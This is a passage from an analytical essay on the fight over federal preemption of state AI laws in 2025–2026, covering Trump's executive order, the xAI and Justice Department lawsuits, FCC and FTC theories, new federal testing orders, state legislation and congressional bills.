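Chilson defended the order, but his forecasts about the funding were similar to Mowshowitz's. He expected little from part of section 5, because he suspected that the federal grants other than the broadband money did not add up to a massive amount, and he thought most agencies would resent the extra work and keep the affected sums small. He considered the broadband condition one of the legally riskier parts of the order, because large telecommunications companies expected to receive that money from the states and could afford to sue.

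### What voters and companies wanted

Mowshowitz called preemption "deeply unpopular" and credited his numbers to Brad Wilcox, a sociologist at the Institute for Family Studies. The numbers most likely came from a November 2025 survey by the institute and the polling firm YouGov. *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports that the survey asked voters about "Congress adding a provision to a military spending bill" to block states from regulating AI. Fifty-seven percent opposed this and 19 percent supported it. The sample size was 1,000, according to the institute's *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026).

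The wording probably raised the opposition somewhat, because some people dislike attaching any unrelated provision to a defense bill. But the defense bill is unlikely to explain much of the November figure, since the institute had found nearly the same result in June when it asked about the moratorium. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reported that among 763 people who had voted in 2024, 55 percent were opposed, 18 percent were in favor and 27 percent were unsure. The November question did not mention national rules to replace the state ones, so it cannot show what voters would think of a bargain like Ball's. The polls are good evidence that voters disliked preemption without a replacement, which is the kind Mowshowitz was attacking.

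His claims about the companies were weaker. He wrote that no technology company except a16z was actively supporting even a law to preempt the states, let alone an executive order, and that he had seen no sign that Google, OpenAI or Meta wanted one. But Meta had joined Microsoft in pushing for the summer's moratorium. In its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI said it had "consistently argued" for consistent federal guidelines. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and a16z both backed Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million that campaigned for preemption. Mowshowitz mentioned in the same post that the fund had vowed to defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had worked on New York's RAISE Act, but he described it as a16z's.

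Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Czar Sacks on Trump's AI Executive Order (Video)* (2025) described the order as a win for technology leaders who had pressed for preemption. Mowshowitz partly agreed. When a Wall Street Journal columnist portrayed the order as a victory for Big Tech, Mowshowitz called that the obvious reading, but wrote a few lines later that "Big tech doesn't want this win."

A narrower version of his claim is easier to defend. Asking for federal guidelines is different from asking the president to attack state laws before those guidelines exist, and OpenAI's letter asked only for guidelines. But large companies had plainly lobbied for preemption. *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues that if state laws really threatened American leadership, companies should have accepted substantial federal rules in exchange for removing them. Instead, influential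 voices in the industry began by seeking a ten-year ban on state laws and offered no federal rules in return. This argument supports Mowshowitz's main objection better than his own account of the companies does.

### The offer in 2026

The White House published its legislative framework, a four-page outline, in March 2026. Mowshowitz went through it line by line in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, and in the subtitle he revised his verdict to "My Offer Is (Still Almost) Nothing". He was glad that the framework treated Congress as the place to make policy. He liked a section that would stop the federal government from coercing AI companies over content, and he accepted the idea of age checks on AI services that children are likely to use.

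Mowshowitz's central complaint had not changed. The outline would bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when other people use their models unlawfully, but it proposed no federal rules on either subject. It recommended that Congress not create a new body to regulate AI, and it contained no transparency requirement. It mentioned frontier models only in calling for national security agencies to understand them and plan for the risks. Mowshowitz saw it largely as an attempt to block SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them. He could imagine accepting the framework, however, if it spared state laws on frontier risks and Congress wrote the rest well.

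Chilson called the outline a "serious framework", and Ball and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also supported it. The foundation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) described a consensus that there should be no federal preemption "without a corresponding national framework". Mowshowitz had accused the White House of ignoring this principle in December, but by March the dispute was about how much a framework had to contain.

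Later in 2026 Trump signed a different order, on testing frontier models. It set up a nominally voluntary system in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The tests were to cover the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the government would classify the benchmarking process. Mowshowitz thought companies could not really refuse and officials might abuse the arrangement, and he wanted Congress to replace it with a law as soon as possible. He still supported the order because he thought the alternative was to do nothing, which he wrote was "not really a viable option anymore." He called the order a stark defeat for Sacks and the faction that opposed all regulation.

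By then, members of Congress were working on a more substantial trade, the draft Great American AI Act. In it, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted what LawAI called "genuinely consequential" federal policies, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wanted stronger oversight of AI, accepted broad preemption. LawAI thought a similar bill would be an excellent first step if it displaced fewer state laws and gave the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

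## Was the order lawful, and what had it done by December 2026?

A president may tell the Attorney General to sue states and tell agencies to review their grants, so the order itself was hard to attack in court. The legal disputes concern what officials might do under it. After the signing, Bullock (2025) went through the order's provisions in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. He thought the government would probably lose most of its arguments, but was much less sure it would lose on the broadband money.

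### Interstate commerce and the pork case

The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. The Justice Department memo repeated the order's grounds for suing, starting with the claim that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

That claim rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on the states that courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate trade. The clearest violation is protectionism, such as a tax that only out-of-state sellers pay. Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws are also invalid because they burden interstate commerce too heavily, even though they treat local and outside companies alike.

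People who make this argument usually rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case about an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. The Court held that a law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce is invalid if its burden is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz applied that test to proposals such as New York's RAISE Act, arguing that they were unlikely to make anyone much safer and so had little benefit to weigh against the burden.

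The obstacle to a challenge is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 decision that upheld California's pork rules. Bullock reads it as holding that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favors in-state businesses, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't do. *Ross* did not overrule *Pike*, so a challenge is still possible, but a judge would have to find that a safety law does little for safety when a legislature had decided otherwise. Justice Gorsuch wrote in *Ross* that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". Bullock expected the best-known frontier safety laws to survive, though he thought a state that exempted its own developers from a burdensome rule would probably lose.

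The order's other suggested argument is that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws, but this is weak because there are few federal AI regulations. Bullock also noted that a company hurt by a preempted law could sue without the government's help, and in December 2025 he knew of no such suit against the most prominent state laws.

### xAI and the Colorado AI Act

Elon Musk's xAI did sue over Colorado's law on 9 April 2026, mainly on other grounds. It argued that an AI model is a form of expression and that the Colorado AI Act therefore violated the First Amendment, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI claimed the act forced companies to speak, favored some viewpoints over others and burdened users' own speech. xAI also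 claimed that the act was too vague and that it violated the Commerce Clause and the Equal Protection Clause.

The First Amendment theory is probably more dangerous to state laws than the commerce theory, because judges usually examine limits on speech more strictly than ordinary business regulation. It could also apply to SB 53, which requires developers to publish information. The closest test so far is xAI's suit against AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data. A district court refused to block that law during the case, and xAI's appeal was pending in late April 2026.

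On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the Colorado case. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law. The government relied only on equal protection. It argued that the act compelled discrimination, because companies liable for unequal results would have to adjust their models by race or sex. It also argued that the act's exception for AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination authorized discrimination.

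The first argument has the same weakness as Trump's complaint in the order, since the act covered only treatment or impact that was already "unlawful". The second had firmer support in the text. Neither was one of the two theories the order had put forward. Cooper and colleagues noted that the government's complaint did not discuss the act's interstate effects and that its press statement did not mention the task force. The order's catch-all for "otherwise unlawful" laws would still cover the case.

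No judge decided whether the act was constitutional. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause because legislators might soon change the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), Colorado could not penalize violations occurring up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

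Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). LawFuel reports that the pause on enforcement also applies to the new law. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC thought the rewrite might make some or all of xAI's claims moot, but the law firm McDermott, in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended on 8 October 2026, with a hearing on the state's proposed rules due on 26 October.

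It is unclear how much the order contributed to the repeal. Colorado had already delayed the act in August 2025, and a group that Polis formed released a draft replacement on 17 March 2026, according to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado*. xAI sued three weeks later. But StateScoop reported in late April that nobody had introduced a bill based on the group's proposals, with the session due to end in mid-May. Polis signed one twenty days after the Justice Department intervened. The National Law Review attributed the effort partly to pressure from the administration. Most likely, Polis already wanted to retreat from the act and the lawsuit made him do so sooner.

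xAI brought another case in July, against a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of intimate parts that the original picture did not show. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its passage to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, and that xAI appealed the same day.

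The department's choice of case is awkward for the White House. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from 14 June, noted that the White House had said it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children. A ban on making fake nude pictures of people looks very much like consumer protection.

### Conditions on money

Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states, but an agency can impose only the conditions that Congress has allowed. Congress wrote a formula for dividing the BEAD money, and Bullock found nothing in the statute that appeared to let the Commerce Department withhold a state's share for reasons unrelated to broadband. In the order, Trump tries to connect AI laws to broadband by claiming that fragmented AI laws threaten broadband projects and the AI applications that need fast networks. Bullock found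 this hard to take seriously, since a transparency rule for AI companies has almost no bearing on whether anyone can lay cable.

A recent case favors the states. In 2025 the Transportation Department tried to require grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled that November that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Spending Clause, the part of the Constitution that governs federal spending.

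States defending their BEAD money would have a harder time. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the general statute on agency procedure, which makes it hard to challenge a decision as arbitrary. In suits under the BEAD statute itself, a court can overturn a decision essentially only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could reply that this limit doesn't protect an agency that exceeds its authority, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. Mowshowitz expected courts to reject the threat, but Bullock was more cautious, concluding that "no one knows for sure" who would win.

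States would have to challenge the order's wider threat to discretionary grants one grant at a time. Congress has given some agencies so much discretion that they may be able to refuse money for almost any reason. Most grants are probably safer, because Congress never expected agencies to use them against state AI laws.

The order's threat to states' broadband (BEAD) funding depended on the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws, which would identify the states the funding condition covered. The list was due on 11 March 2026. S&P Global Market Intelligence described it as a road map for the task force. Cooper and colleagues wrote on 29 April, seven weeks after the deadline, that Commerce had still not released it.

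The ABC News report found no indication by 14 June, six months after the signing, that the White House had withheld money under the order. It also found no indication that the administration had gone to court against a state AI law, which is true only if joining xAI's Colorado case doesn't count. The threat of losing money may still have frightened some legislators.

### The two commissions and SB 53

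SB 53 shows how little the FCC and the FTC could do about the laws that worried Mowshowitz most.

The FCC would have to adopt its own disclosure standard and declare that it overrides California's. It needs authority from Congress to do that, and the Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications services, which AI models are not. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, had said in 2025 that the commission was "taking a look" at whether the act went further. Bullock found near-universal agreement among experts that it does not. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and expect clear language from Congress before an agency claims power over a major question. The FCC's deadline was to run from publication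 of the Commerce list, so as of 29 April the period had not begun.

The FTC faces a different problem with SB 53. It argues that a state cannot require a company to deceive customers, but it is difficult to see how SB 53 does that, since the law makes developers publish information and does not dictate a model's answers.

The theory was better suited to Colorado's law, and the FTC applied it to that law. On 1 July 2026, sixteen weeks late, the FTC issued its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. In it, the commission argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model away from what they reasonably expect, even to obey a state law. The FTC also said that a law such as Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had replaced that law seven weeks before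 the FTC issued the statement.

The proposal also concedes that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by telling the truth about what its model aims to do. If so, the company could often obey both the state law and the federal one, and the conflict would mostly disappear. Bullock had made much the same point in December 2025, and as far as he knew the FTC had never used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told the commission that it lacked authority to preempt state laws at all. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, from the law firm Steptoe, took the theory more seriously and said it could substantially affect state AI laws, although the FTC had framed the statement as guidance. Public comments closed on 31 July.

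### What the White House offered instead

The administration completed the legislative recommendation that the order required, and the White House released it as a framework on 20 March 2026. Besides preemption, the administration asked Congress for laws protecting children, intellectual property and free speech, ABC News reported. Mowshowitz's phrase "blank sheet of paper" was therefore no longer literally accurate, though the framework contained almost nothing on the risks of frontier models.

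The separate testing order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which Trump signed on 2 June, created the first federal system for examining those models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency administers the classified benchmarks. The order also created a clearinghouse for agencies, technology companies and operators of services such as power and hospitals to find and fix software weaknesses. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a major change from the administration's hands-off approach.

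The White House went further on 29 September, when it presented an order on "super intelligence" together with an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). By 4 December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). These measures filled part of the gap that Mowshowitz had complained about, but they did not displace any state law, and a later president could drop them because Congress had not enacted them.

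### The states in 2026

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press in June that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Republicans wrote some of the 2026 bills. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill almost unanimously. It built on California's and New York's laws and also required an independent auditor. In mid-June, the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying "we're pretty independent."

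On 2 June, Connecticut enacted a law covering frontier models, companion chatbots and automated hiring tools. Its first provisions took effect on 1 October. According to Mills, California's 2026 session produced more than two dozen bills on privacy and AI. One of them, SB 813, made California the first state to certify independent organizations that check AI companies' safety claims. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend stronger safety plans. He was expected to extend these to incidents where developers lose control of a model.

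There is some evidence that states retreated. ABC News described legislators giving up on broad laws, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, in favor of narrower ones. But it attributed this to governors who had vetoed or derailed earlier bills that seemed too hard on the industry, and some of those vetoes came before the order. Colorado is the best example of a state changing course under federal pressure, but the pressure was only part of the cause. In Utah, the White House opposed a bill by writing to legislators, which it could have done without the order.

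### Congress in December 2026

Congress had still not passed a preemption law. The closest thing to a deal was a draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described on 4 June. Within days, the draft drew what the Associated Press called "withering criticism" from important members of both parties.

On 23 July Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would have required the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. In a summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors promised uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer,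 but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The proposals under discussion on 4 December were stricter with companies and restricted states less. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious ones: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

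The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which Hashim thought would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Maloy was the only Republican who had formally backed any of the three. Obernolte had not joined the revised version of his own bill, though Trahan was still talking to him. All three bills would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress in January, when Democrats were due to take control.
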